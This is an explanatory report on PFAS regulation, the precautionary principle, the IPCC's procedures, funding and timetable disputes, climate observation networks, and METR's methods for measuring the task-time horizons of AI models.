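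Ken Cook of the Environmental Working Group, a campaign organisation, said the plan may break the same law, which requires any revised standard to protect health at least as well as the old one (LaMotte, 2026, *Key landmark regulations against ‘forever’ toxins removed by Trump administration*). Chemical manufacturers want the court to strike down the 2024 limits as arbitrary, and water companies argue that polluters should pay for the treatment.

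The Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water* reports that the federal appeals court in Washington refused in January to strike down the four disputed standards without a full hearing, and heard the case on 18 September. According to Jones (2026), *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards*, neither proposal was final on 21 November. All the 2024 limits were therefore still in force on that date.

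### Restricting ten thousand substances at once

The EU restricted PFOS from 2008 and PFOA from 2020, and later added several related groups. Under the Stockholm Convention, the treaty on long-lasting pollutants, governments agreed to global controls on PFOS in 2009 and on PFOA in 2019. In January 2023 Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden proposed that the EU restrict nearly all PFAS together. Their definition covers any substance with at least one carbon atom of a certain fully fluorinated type, except for a few subgroups that break down. More than 10,000 substances fit this definition.

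The case for treating PFAS as one group rests mainly on persistence. If a chemical never breaks down, constant emissions make the amount in the environment rise without limit and eventually reach any level that proves harmful. By then nobody can remove it. But a persistent substance may be harmless. ECHA's risk committee accepts that there is little evidence of toxicity for fluoropolymers, the PFAS plastics that include Teflon, according to Mondaq's *RAC And Draft SEAC Opinions Support REACH PFAS Restriction With Targeted Derogations* (2026). The committee still wants the restriction to include them because making and disposing of them releases other PFAS. That is a good reason to control the factories and the waste, but by itself a weaker reason to ban every product.

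The committee estimated that a comprehensive restriction could cut PFAS emissions by about 96% over 30 years (Mondaq, *ECHA Committees Advance Broad PFAS Restriction Under REACH*, 2026). A second committee, on costs and benefits, found that an immediate total ban would be disproportionate because some uses have no substitute yet. On 19 November 2026, the second committee adopted its final opinion, which supports a ban on the whole group with exemptions for particular uses and a normal transition of 18 months. It did not have time to assess eight sectors in detail, including machinery, printing and military uses, and recommends exempting them until they have been assessed (Greenberg Traurig, *EU-Wide PFAS Restrictions Move Forward Under REACH*, 2026).

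The European Commission must now draft the binding text, and member states will vote on it. Lawyers disagree about how long this will take. White & Case's *Europe’s PFAS restriction proposal is moving forward* (2026) mentions adoption in 2027. Keller and Heckman's *Second Public Consultation on PFAS EU Restriction Just Started* (National Law Review, 2026) gives 2029 or 2030 as the expected publication date. Most exemptions would last 13.5 years from publication, so on the later estimate some uses would continue until about 2043.

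According to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction* (2026), the evaluation alone took almost five and a half years from the first formal notice in July 2021. Regulating PFAS as a group avoids a long series of separate restrictions, but officials then have to examine every use of every PFAS at once.

### The precautionary principle

Campaigners want the Commission to use the precautionary principle to settle the remaining doubts about PFAS. The principle has been part of the EU's treaties since 1992, but people use the name for rules of very different strength. The Rio Declaration, which governments also adopted in 1992, only rules out using uncertainty as an excuse to delay cost-effective measures. A government can accept this and still decide that a particular measure costs too much.

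A stronger version obliges governments to act once there are reasonable grounds for concern. The strongest reverses the burden of proof. In 1998 scientists and activists meeting at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, declared that the proponent of an activity, rather than the public, should bear that burden.

A strict requirement that manufacturers prove their products safe would call for evidence that tests can rarely provide. Suppose a manufacturer must show with 95% confidence that its product harms fewer than one person in 10,000. Even if nobody in the trial is harmed, the trial needs about 30,000 people, because with that many there is still a 5% chance (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰) of missing a risk of one in 10,000. For cancers that appear after twenty years, the trial would also have to last twenty years. In practice, REACH requires a fixed list of tests and allows sales to begin when the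 file is complete, so it is closer to a disclosure rule than a requirement to prove safety.

### Wildavsky and Sunstein

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued against trying to prevent hypothetical harms in *Searching for Safety* (1988). In his view, most conjectured dangers never materialise, and nobody can tell in advance which ones will, so money spent preventing the wrong ones is unavailable for coping with those that do. He also pointed out that new products often replace more dangerous ones, and that richer societies tend to be healthier. He therefore preferred resilience, the ability to notice damage and recover from it, and would reserve prevention for well-understood dangers.

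Wildavsky's advice works best where mistakes show up quickly and people can undo them. A bad batch of food makes customers ill within days, and the shop can withdraw it. PFOS spread through the blood of almost the whole population before anyone could say what it did, and no one can withdraw it from the groundwater. The resilience he recommends also depends on someone noticing the damage, and the people who first noticed it with PFAS had a commercial interest in keeping quiet. His argument is therefore strong against applying precaution to everything new, but weak against applying it to substances that persist and spread.

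Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, made a different objection to the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Precautions create risks of their own, so a principle that forbids any action that might cause serious harm would also forbid the precautions. For example, a country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others, typically familiar ones.

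When refiners removed lead from petrol, many replaced it with MTBE, which raised the octane rating but leaked from underground tanks and gave drinking water a foul taste. The European Environment Agency included MTBE as a case in its 2001 study. Foams containing PFAS put out fuel fires very effectively, and the US Navy adopted them widely after a fire on an aircraft carrier killed 134 men in 1967.

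Sunstein's objection defeats the strongest version of the principle but hardly affects the Rio version, which leaves room to compare risks. Sunstein accepts special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that governments also consider the costs and risks of those precautions. ECHA's committee on costs and benefits did roughly what he recommends when it assessed, for each use, whether a substitute exists and what a ban would cost society. The assessment took time, and the emissions continued meanwhile.

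### Two collections of late lessons

The defenders' main evidence is two European Environment Agency studies of cases where action came late. The fourteen cases in the 2001 study range from asbestos, benzene and PCBs to overfishing and mad cow disease. The agency found that in most of them, people had been wrongly certain that there was no harm, which delayed prevention. It also thought that a lack of political will had mattered even more than a lack of trusted information.

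The editors drew twelve lessons, several of them about knowledge. Governments should pay for long-term monitoring, look for blind spots and allow for how people actually use products. They should also listen to laypeople as well as specialists, which would have helped Wilbur Tennant. Other lessons are about judgement, such as examining a product's claimed benefits, comparing it with alternatives and keeping regulators independent of interested parties. The last lesson is to avoid "paralysis by analysis" by acting when there are reasonable grounds for concern.

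The first lesson on the list is to take account of ignorance as well as uncertainty. Uncertainty means knowing what might go wrong but not how likely it is, while ignorance means not having thought of the danger at all, as when nobody suspected that polar clouds would help to destroy ozone. Broad monitoring and a choice of several technologies help against ignorance, but more precise estimates of known risks don't.

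The 2013 volume added twenty case studies, including some on technologies whose risks were still in dispute. The European Environment Agency acknowledges that most cases in both volumes are ones where nobody acted on early warnings. It chose authors who knew their subjects well, often because they had taken part in the events. Joseph Farman, for example, wrote the chapter on ozone. However, such authors may be harsh in judging the people who ignored them.

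A collection of ignored warnings that turned out to be right can show how delay happens, but not how often warnings are right, which a government needs to know before it adopts a general policy of heeding them. Suppose scientists raise 1,000 warnings, and acting on each costs €1 million. If 50 of the dangers are real and each would do €30 million of damage, acting on every warning costs €1 billion and prevents €1.5 billion of damage. If only 20 are real, it prevents €600 million of damage, which is less than it costs. Either case would produce enough disasters to fill both volumes, so reading them wouldn't reveal which case is real.

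The 2013 volume may contain a false alarm. One chapter treats early studies linking mobile phones to brain tumours as a warning to act on. In 2024 a review commissioned by the World Health Organization found that mobile phones probably do not cause brain cancer.

Hansen, von Krauss and Tickner tried to supply the missing half of the evidence by counting false alarms. In a study first published in 2007, they reviewed 88 alleged cases and accepted four. They excluded risks that proved real and those still in dispute, along with alarms that had never led to regulation, cases where critics had defined the risk too narrowly, and cases where one risk had replaced another. Some of these exclusions suit their purpose of judging regulation. But an alarm that frightens people without leading to a law can still do harm, and Sunstein objects precisely to precautions that merely swap one risk for another.

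Bans also make false alarms harder to discover, because few people will pay to prove that a substance is safe once it is off the market. If research eventually identified one in ten wrongly banned substances, four proven false alarms would imply about forty in total. Nobody knows the true fraction, so the number of proven false alarms can't establish how often precaution goes wrong.

### A UN panel for chemicals

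Climate and ozone have had international assessment bodies since the 1980s. Chemicals as a whole had none, although expert committees review particular substances for treaties such as the Stockholm Convention. In 2022 the UN Environment Assembly called for a panel on chemicals, waste and pollution, and governments established it on 20 June 2025 in Punta del Este, Uruguay. Geneva Environment Network's *Science for Delivering the Global Framework on Chemicals* (2026) lists the panel's five functions: scan for new problems, assess current ones, provide up-to-date information, help countries share it, and build up expertise where it is scarce. The panel identifies policy options but has no power to regulate.

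Governments had agreed on three rules of procedure before its first session: decisions on substance need consensus, decisions on procedure can go to a vote, and changing the rules needs consensus. The other rules were still in draft when the session opened in Geneva on 2 February 2026. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin counted 127 members there.

In five days they elected a chair, Osvaldo Álvarez Pérez of Chile, and most of the governing bureau, but they never formally adopted an agenda. Eastern European countries had nominated more candidates than they had seats, and Russia opposed a vote that its nominee might lose. Colombia proposed borrowing the rules of the UN Environment Assembly for the session. Saudi Arabia objected on behalf of the Asia-Pacific group, with support from Russia, Brazil and others, and wanted the panel to finish its own rules.

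By Friday, members working through the draft a second time had agreed on 12 of its 50 rules. They had not set up a trust fund or chosen between Nairobi and Geneva for the secretariat, and they had hardly discussed the expert committee that is supposed to do the scientific work. One observer thought a first assessment in 2030 would be very ambitious.

Álvarez called an informal meeting in Bangkok from 1 to 3 October, which ninety members attended, and scheduled a briefing on the outcome for 14 December, according to Geneva Environment Network's *Briefing on the Outcome of the Informal Technical Meeting* (2026). The first session has not yet resumed. The ozone panels had an easier start because a treaty already set limits, and its parties needed the panels' advice to revise them. The chemicals panel has no such treaty, so a government that dislikes the likely findings loses little by delaying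 the panel.

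## The IPCC and the global climate observing system, from 1988

Like the chemicals panel, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) began before there was a treaty to advise. In 1985, scientists meeting at Villach, Austria, warned that by the middle of the 21st century the world could warm more than ever before in human history, and urged governments to consider a treaty. The meeting's sponsors set up a small advisory group whose members spoke only for themselves. US officials disagreed about how serious the danger was, and their government pressed for a panel in which states would take part. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) founded the IPCC in 1988. Involving governments did not slow progress at first. The IPCC published its first report in 1990, and governments signed the UN climate convention in 1992.

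The IPCC has 195 member countries and does no research or monitoring of its own. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) lists six assessment reports, completed between 1990 and 2023. Separate working groups write the three main parts of each report, which cover the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and mitigation (cutting emissions), and a shorter synthesis follows.

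### How scientists and governments write a report

Experts draft an outline, and the member governments agree on it. Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, and the scientists who lead each working group choose among them for expertise and regional balance. The authors are unpaid. Other experts review their first draft, experts and governments review the second, and governments comment once more before the final meeting. The authors must answer every comment in writing. For the 2021 report on the physical science, 234 authors answered about 78,000 comments.

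Governments accept the long chapters without editing them, but they approve the summary for policymakers line by line, and a single objection can hold up a sentence for hours. The authors attend and can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters. Governments can leave a finding out of the summary or phrase it more cautiously, but they can't insert one that the authors reject. UNEP's director called the IPCC's procedures a model for other bodies, and some people want to copy them for AI.

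IPCC reports also use fixed terms for probability. "Virtually certain" means at least 99%, "extremely likely" at least 95%, "very likely" at least 90% and "likely" at least 66%. "About as likely as not" covers 33 to 66%, and matching terms for lower probabilities go down to "exceptionally unlikely", at most 1%. A separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, describes how good the evidence is and how far experts agree on it. Authors can use it where they have no basis for a number.

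Many readers overlook how much uncertainty terms such as "likely" allow. The IPCC's range of 2.5 to 4 °C for climate sensitivity is a "likely" range, so the chance that the true value lies outside it may be as high as one in three. If half of that chance lies above the range, the probability of more than 4 °C may be as high as one in six. David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that people who read sentences from IPCC reports took "very likely" to mean much less than 90%, even with the official definitions in front of them. Printing the numbers beside the words reduced the misunderstanding.

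### Human influence, from 1990 to 2021

The IPCC's first report, in 1990, found that the world had warmed by 0.3 to 0.6 °C over the previous century. The warming agreed with model predictions, but natural variation could have produced a change of the same size. The report said that unequivocal detection of the enhanced greenhouse effect was unlikely for another decade or more.

In 1995 the second report concluded that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate". At the approval meeting in Madrid, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait had resisted any such statement, and delegates argued at length over the adjective before they replaced "appreciable" with "discernible". The evidence behind it came from a method called fingerprinting. Each possible cause of warming leaves its own pattern, such as the cooling of the stratosphere that carbon dioxide causes. Researchers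 use models to calculate the pattern for each cause, and then find the combination that best matches the observations:

y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + ε

Here y is the observed pattern of temperature change, and x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the patterns the models predict for greenhouse gases, for other human influences such as sulphate particles, and for the sun and volcanoes. Natural variability is ε. Each β is the factor that scales a predicted pattern to fit the observations. Suppose the models predict 1.5 °C of greenhouse warming and β₁ is 0.9, with a 95% range of 0.7 to 1.1. The range excludes 0, so the greenhouse pattern is present in the data. The range also includes 1, so the size of the pattern agrees with the prediction. The best estimate of greenhouse warming is 0.9 × 1.5, or 1.35 °C.

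The weak point is ε, because the measured record is too short to show how much the climate varies on its own over a century, and researchers estimate this largely from models. If the models varied too little, the ranges would be too narrow. IPCC authors have allowed for this by wording their conclusions more cautiously than the calculations alone would require.

Later reports attributed warming to humans with increasing confidence. In 2001 the IPCC judged it likely that greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming of the previous fifty years, and in 2007 very likely. The 2013 report said human influence was extremely likely to have been the dominant cause of warming since the mid-twentieth century. The 2021 report gave no probability, calling it unequivocal that human influence had warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. It estimated the human contribution since the late nineteenth century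 at 1.07 °C, almost exactly the observed warming.

Better methods explain part of this progress, but much of it came from the warming itself. If natural variation typically shifts the temperature by 0.3 °C over a century, a warming of 0.45 °C is one and a half times that variation, and 1.1 °C is more than three and a half times. In 1990 the IPCC was already certain that emissions would cause additional warming, because it relied on the physics of the gases and on simulations rather than on detection. A government that waited from 1990 for the word "unequivocal" would have waited 31 years, during which people released about half of all the carbon dioxide ever emitted from fossil fuels.

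### What the world agrees to measure

To compare patterns over the whole globe, scientists need measurements that no country could make alone. In 1992 the WMO, UNEP and two other international bodies created the Global Climate Observing System (GCOS) to work out what the world should measure and how well. GCOS's *Statement at SBSTA 64* (2026) describes how it sets common requirements, reports on how far existing observations meet them, and plans how to close the gaps. GCOS does not own any satellites or stations itself.

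The Global Climate Observing System (GCOS) sets requirements for measuring about 55 essential climate variables, including air temperature, carbon dioxide, sea level, soil moisture and glaciers. An essential climate variable is a physical, chemical or biological quantity, or a group of linked quantities, that is critical for describing the Earth's climate and feasible to observe worldwide at a reasonable cost. For each variable, GCOS specifies how closely spaced, frequent and accurate the measurements should be, and how much they may drift. The limit on drift is often the strictest, because a thermometer that drifts by a tenth of a degree every decade distorts the temperature trend, even though a constant error of half a degree would not affect it.

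Since 1992, satellites have measured sea level by timing a radar pulse to the surface and back. Each satellite lasts only some years, so its successor first follows the same track about a minute behind, and both measure nearly the same water. If two such readings typically differ by 30 mm because of random error, averaging 10,000 independent comparisons gives the offset between the satellites to within 30/√10,000, or 0.3 mm. Weatherhead and colleagues recommended the same side-by-side comparison for instruments on the ground.

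Scientists use coastal tide gauges, corrected for land that is rising or sinking, to check whether a satellite drifts later in its life, which a comparison in space can't show. In 2015 a team led by Christopher Watson used this method to find that the first satellite had overstated sea level rise in the 1990s. Correcting the early readings lowered the overall trend and suggested that the rise had been speeding up since.

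The oceans provide another check. About 4,000 floats of the Argo programme drift with the currents, and every ten days they sink to 2,000 metres and measure temperature and salinity on the way up. Hardly anyone ever recovers a float to recalibrate it, so analysts compare it with its neighbours and with precise measurements from research ships. They can also add up the causes of sea-level rise:

total rise = expansion of warming water + water added from ice and land

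Between 2006 and 2018 sea level rose about 3.7 mm a year. Expansion accounted for 1.4 mm and added water for about 2.2 mm, a sum within 0.1 mm of the total. In 2006 the oceanographer Josh Willis and two colleagues reported that the upper ocean had cooled since 2003. The result did not fit satellite measurements of sea level and of the Earth's energy balance. Within a year they had traced it to faulty floats, which assigned temperatures to the wrong depths, and to older probes that read too warm. The cooling disappeared once they removed those errors. Scientists relying on a single network, however well run, would probably have taken longer to find the mistake.

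### Who pays for the observations

National weather services, research agencies and space agencies pay for nearly all of the observing system. The United States has supplied about half of the Argo floats, so its budget decisions affect far more than the Mauna Loa record. The data are free, so every country can use them, but each has a reason to leave the cost to others. If an ocean buoy costs €1 million and brings fifty countries benefits of €100,000 each, the total benefit is five times the cost, but no single country gains enough to justify buying the buoy itself.

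Poor countries often can't afford to run the weather stations that forecasters elsewhere need. A UN fund, the Systematic Observations Financing Facility, helps pay for them, and GCOS works with it. But GCOS reported in 2026 that some networks on the ground and at sea had shrunk, and warned that the loss of a single contributor would interrupt some global data records. GCOS's own programme depends on voluntary contributions, which are falling, and it described the programme's future as "at serious risk". It plans to publish a new status report and a list of urgent repairs early in 2027.

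European governments solved a similar problem for acid rain in 1984, when they agreed by treaty to fund the monitoring programme EMEP. Governments have never made a comparable agreement for climate observation, although the climate convention commits its parties to systematic observation. The secretariat accounts for a small part of the cost, and the satellites would keep flying without it. The effects of losing it would appear more gradually, because agencies would choose instruments to suit their own needs and nobody would be responsible for foreseeing gaps in the observations.

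### Criticisms of the IPCC

Many scientists complain that the reports come too slowly. The 2021 report on physical science covered papers accepted by January of that year, and its successor will not appear before spring 2028. Until then, no full IPCC assessment will cover the record heat of 2023 and 2024. The IPCC can produce special reports on narrower questions, as it did in 2018 on warming of 1.5 °C. Since 2023, Piers Forster and colleagues have also published yearly updates of the main figures using the IPCC's methods. These updates meet much of the need for current numbers, but governments have not approved them and can ignore them more easily.

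Critics also complain that a text hundreds of people must accept will understate the danger. In 2007 the IPCC projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 cm by the end of the century. The range excluded any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow, because nobody could calculate it. The IPCC disclosed this in the summary, but many readers took 59 cm as the upper limit. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama", partly because they fear critics will call them alarmist.

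The IPCC now deals with this problem more openly. Its 2021 report added that a sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out under very high emissions. The IPCC has also overstated risks. Its 2007 report on impacts claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a figure that had no sound source but survived every round of review. After the error came to light, an outside review in 2010 recommended stricter checks and a policy on conflicts of interest. The evidence therefore shows that the IPCC has had trouble conveying risks that models can't yet quantify, but not that it has a general bias towards reassurance. The early ozone estimates similarly left out the reactions on polar clouds.

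Critics also accuse governments of weakening the summaries. In Berlin in 2014, delegates removed graphs that showed emissions by country income group and cut most of a section on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, an economist who had led the chapter on which that section was based, complained that the result was more a summary by policymakers than a summary for them. The full report kept the deleted material, but few politicians would look for it there.

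Approval takes effort, but once governments have adopted a summary, its findings count as facts that all of them recognise, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Klimawandel* (2026). Michael Oppenheimer, a geoscientist and long-time IPCC author, argues in E&E News' *The IPCC said humans cause climate change* that this trust in the findings let governments negotiate on the basis of the science. His case is good for the physical science, because those findings survived approval and became firmer each time. The Berlin cuts are harder to defend, because they concerned who emits how much, which negotiators particularly needed to know.

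### Foresight and action

The most serious criticism is that the reports changed too little. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by about two thirds since 1990. But an early warning can fail either because it doesn't reach people in a form they can use or because they receive it and decide not to act. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that set no limits for developing countries or that would seriously harm the American economy. These objections concerned cost and fairness, and a more accurate report on the atmosphere would not have resolved them.

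Since about 1990, societies have mostly failed to act on global climate change rather than failed to foresee it. This is less clear for local effects, which models still predict poorly, so a city that built its drains too small may not have had a warning. Failures of action and foresight also affect each other. Companies and governments that did not want to act had a reason to exaggerate the remaining doubts, and the public then had less foresight than the scientists.

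Emissions would probably have risen further without any warning. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft text for the November 2026 climate summit in Antalya, credits governments with lowering expected warming from more than 4 °C, according to some projections before the Paris Agreement of 2015, to around 2.6 °C if countries fully carry out their plans. This comparison overstates the agreement's effect, because the higher figure came from scenarios with implausible growth in coal, cheap solar power would have cut emissions somewhat anyway, and many countries do not fully carry out their plans. Nobody can say how much of the remaining reduction is due to the IPCC, although its reports helped justify the Paris temperature limits.

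### The American withdrawal and the trust fund

Dawn's *Nations fail to break deadlock on UN climate report timing* reported that American officials stayed away from the IPCC's session in Hangzhou, China, in early 2025. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States out of 66 international organisations, including the IPCC and the climate convention. American scientists can still write for the reports, and Kate Calvin, an American, was still co-chair of the mitigation group in March 2026. But the government has ended its payments and given up its say in approving the summaries.

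The IPCC's trust fund, which depends entirely on voluntary contributions, pays for the secretariat and for the travel of scientists and officials from poorer countries. Under President Biden the United States was the largest donor, giving an average of $1.7 million a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Ahead of COP31, an impasse over when the next big climate warning*. Contributions are now 3.5 million Swiss francs a year. The IPCC's chair, the British energy researcher Jim Skea, says they must rise above 5.8 million unless spending falls sharply. Replacing the lost American money, worth about 1.45 million francs, would close at most about 60% of the gap.

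Spending had exceeded contributions since 2024, before the withdrawal. In March 2026 the secretariat projected that the fund would be empty by the end of 2028, when the next reports require the most work. South Korea promised to double its contribution and Sweden to increase its own by 150%. The Netherlands suggested that countries use the UN's scale of membership fees as a guide, which would spread the cost according to wealth. France and others wanted more online meetings to save money. Algeria, Bahrain and Kenya objected or had reservations, because delegates with poor connections and few staff find it hard to negotiate online. Holding more meetings online could therefore deepen the dispute over who gets heard.

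### The timetable of the seventh report

That dispute has held up the seventh report since January 2024. Under the Paris Agreement, countries review their collective progress every five years in a global stocktake, meant to guide their next climate plans. The second stocktake ends in November 2028. IPCC assessments take about seven years, so on their normal schedules the two would coincide only once every 35 years. A task group tried to align them and gave up in 2020. It had considered shortening the IPCC cycle to five years, lengthening it to ten with an update halfway, and keeping it at seven with special reports for the stocktake.

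Most European and Latin American countries, the small island states and the group of least developed countries want all three parts of the seventh report in 2028. They argue that governments should have the latest evidence when they take stock, and that a later assessment would have to wait for the next stocktake in 2033. The least developed countries are particularly concerned about the reports on impacts and mitigation, which also cover finance and the losses they suffer. The group's chair, Adao Soares Barbosa, called delay a betrayal of vulnerable countries, according to Down To Earth's *IPCC fails to agree on climate science report timeline for sixth time* (2026).

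India, Saudi Arabia, Russia and several others want those two reports in 2029. They say that a compressed schedule would make reviews overlap, leave small ministries too little time to read thousands of pages, and exclude research from poorer countries that takes longer to publish. India adds that the IPCC serves the whole world's need for reliable science and shouldn't arrange its work around one political process. Kenya's main concern is the participation of developing countries. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) gives these arguments at length for the Third World Network, an advocacy group based in Malaysia. Authors began work only after their selection in August 2025, which left them less than three years.

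These concerns are reasonable, and scientists from rich countries write most of the literature that the IPCC assesses. But several of the governments raising these concerns also sell or burn large amounts of fossil fuel. Bart van den Hurk, a Dutch co-chair of the group on impacts, has said he suspects deliberate delay, according to Nieuws.nl's *IPCC bereikt akkoord over budget voor 2027*. Motives are hard to prove, and the arguments have to be judged separately from them. Both sides claim to speak for developing countries, which are divided.

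The IPCC could also address much of the concern without waiting until 2029. Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026) reports that Zambia proposed finishing in time for the stocktake while avoiding overlapping reviews and giving developing countries more support. Delegates discussed paying for two representatives from each developing country instead of one. The secretariat estimated that this could raise the cost of completing the seventh report by up to a quarter, a large increase for a fund that is running out.

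When governments met in Addis Ababa from 12 to 16 October 2026, they narrowed seven timetables to four. All four put the physical science report in April or May 2028. In the fastest two, the reports on impacts and mitigation would be complete by September or October 2028. In the third, the impacts report would come out in September 2028 and the mitigation report in February 2029. In the slowest, which is close to what India and Saudi Arabia wanted, they would come out in April and July 2029. The earliest and latest dates for each report are only nine or ten months apart, but the stocktake falls between them.

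As India pointed out in Addis Ababa, even on the fastest timetable the reports would come too late for part of the stocktake, because the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028. This somewhat weakens the case for 2028, though ministers could still use the reports at the final negotiations in November.

Skea suspended the session without a timetable or a budget. It was the sixth failure to agree on the dates, and he called it a "profound disappointment", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Some delegates from small islands and developing countries had already left to catch their flights. Nearly 120 of the 664 authors then promised in an open letter to continue their work on time. They wrote that an assessment can't serve its purpose if it appears after the decisions it was meant to inform, according to UA.News' *Науковці IPCC продовжують роботу над звітами попри глухий кут*, which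 relays a report by Climate Home News.

The session resumed online on 1 December and ended early on 4 December with a 2027 budget of about 10 million francs. That is nearly three times the current contributions, so the IPCC will have to draw on its reserves or find new donors. Opponents of a 2028 deadline had first proposed a partial budget that would have limited the work. According to La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos, pero mantiene disputa sobre fechas*, a French diplomatic source told reporters that these opponents gave way when China joined the majority.

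The governments deferred talks on the timetable to their next meeting, in Singapore in March 2027. They also postponed funding for some of the meetings authors need to prepare the main reports, according to UA.News' *Кліматична група ООН відклала фінансування ключових зустрічей*. The IPCC announced that it could continue all its planned work. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the physical science group, called the announcement "misleading" because the work would continue under very difficult conditions.

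In April Skea said that the reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments agreed on the dates before the end of 2026. Governments will now miss that deadline by at least two months. Unless the deadline allowed some slack, at least one report will come too late for the stocktake, and the countries that wanted 2029 will get much of what they asked for without having persuaded the others.

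## Measuring AI systems and reporting incidents, to December 2026

The IPCC could revise its judgement of human influence every few years because others had spent decades taking comparable climate measurements. Nobody has such a record for AI. The best-known substitute is a chart from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit with about 30 staff in Berkeley, California. The chart goes back to 2019, but METR produced the early points years later by testing old models.

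### How METR measures a time horizon

The chart plots each model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The horizon indicates how difficult the tasks are, not how long a system can run unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR assembles tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to do most of them as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.

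The AI system then attempts every task several times. METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

The fitted values of h and b are those that best match the results. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The exponent b sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 16 hours and b equal to 1, the system completes 80% of four-hour tasks, 67% of eight-hour tasks and 33% of 32-hour tasks.

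In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of claims about AI, calls the 50% mark a low bar that doesn't address reliability at all. On the curve above, tasks would have to be under 51 minutes for 95% success and about ten minutes for 99%. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Marcus's objection matters a great deal to an employer deciding what to delegate, but less to somebody tracking the speed of change, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

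### The trend and the ceiling

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the original paper by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year. With a larger set of tasks, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The 89-day doubling time is equivalent to growth by a factor of about 17 a year.

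A change in the speed of such growth is much harder to detect than the growth itself. Suppose a leading model appears every three months, the trend in horizons doubles three times a year, and individual models scatter around that trend by a factor of two. Detecting the growth would then take about a year and a half, according to the formula of Weatherhead and colleagues adapted to four readings a year. Confirming a speed-up from two doublings a year to three would take about three years, even if the old rate were known exactly, and by then the horizon would have grown several hundredfold.

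METR ran short of hard enough tasks sooner than that. It can place a model on the curve only if the model fails some tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos Preview, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

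Human timings were also scarcest for the longest tasks, where they mattered most. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. Better timings are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

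METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

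### Does an hour stay an hour?

When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the time horizon for a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. The measured growth between the two models therefore rose from 16-fold to 59-fold, although the models were the same. Most of the new estimates lay within the old margins of error, but climate scientists who found this much extra warming after changing thermometers would want to know which thermometer was right.

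When climate scientists change instruments, they run the old and new ones side by side. METR could re-estimate only 14 of 33 models this way, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. Scripps can remeasure an old cylinder of air, but outsiders can't retest a model that its owner has switched off. Models whose weights (the numbers that determine their behaviour) are public could serve as permanent reference standards, since anyone can keep a copy.

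The same proportional increase in time horizon may also reflect a larger gain in ability at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Most of the rise from GPT-4's few minutes in 2023 to the 40 minutes of OpenAI's o1 at the end of 2024 fell within this easier range.

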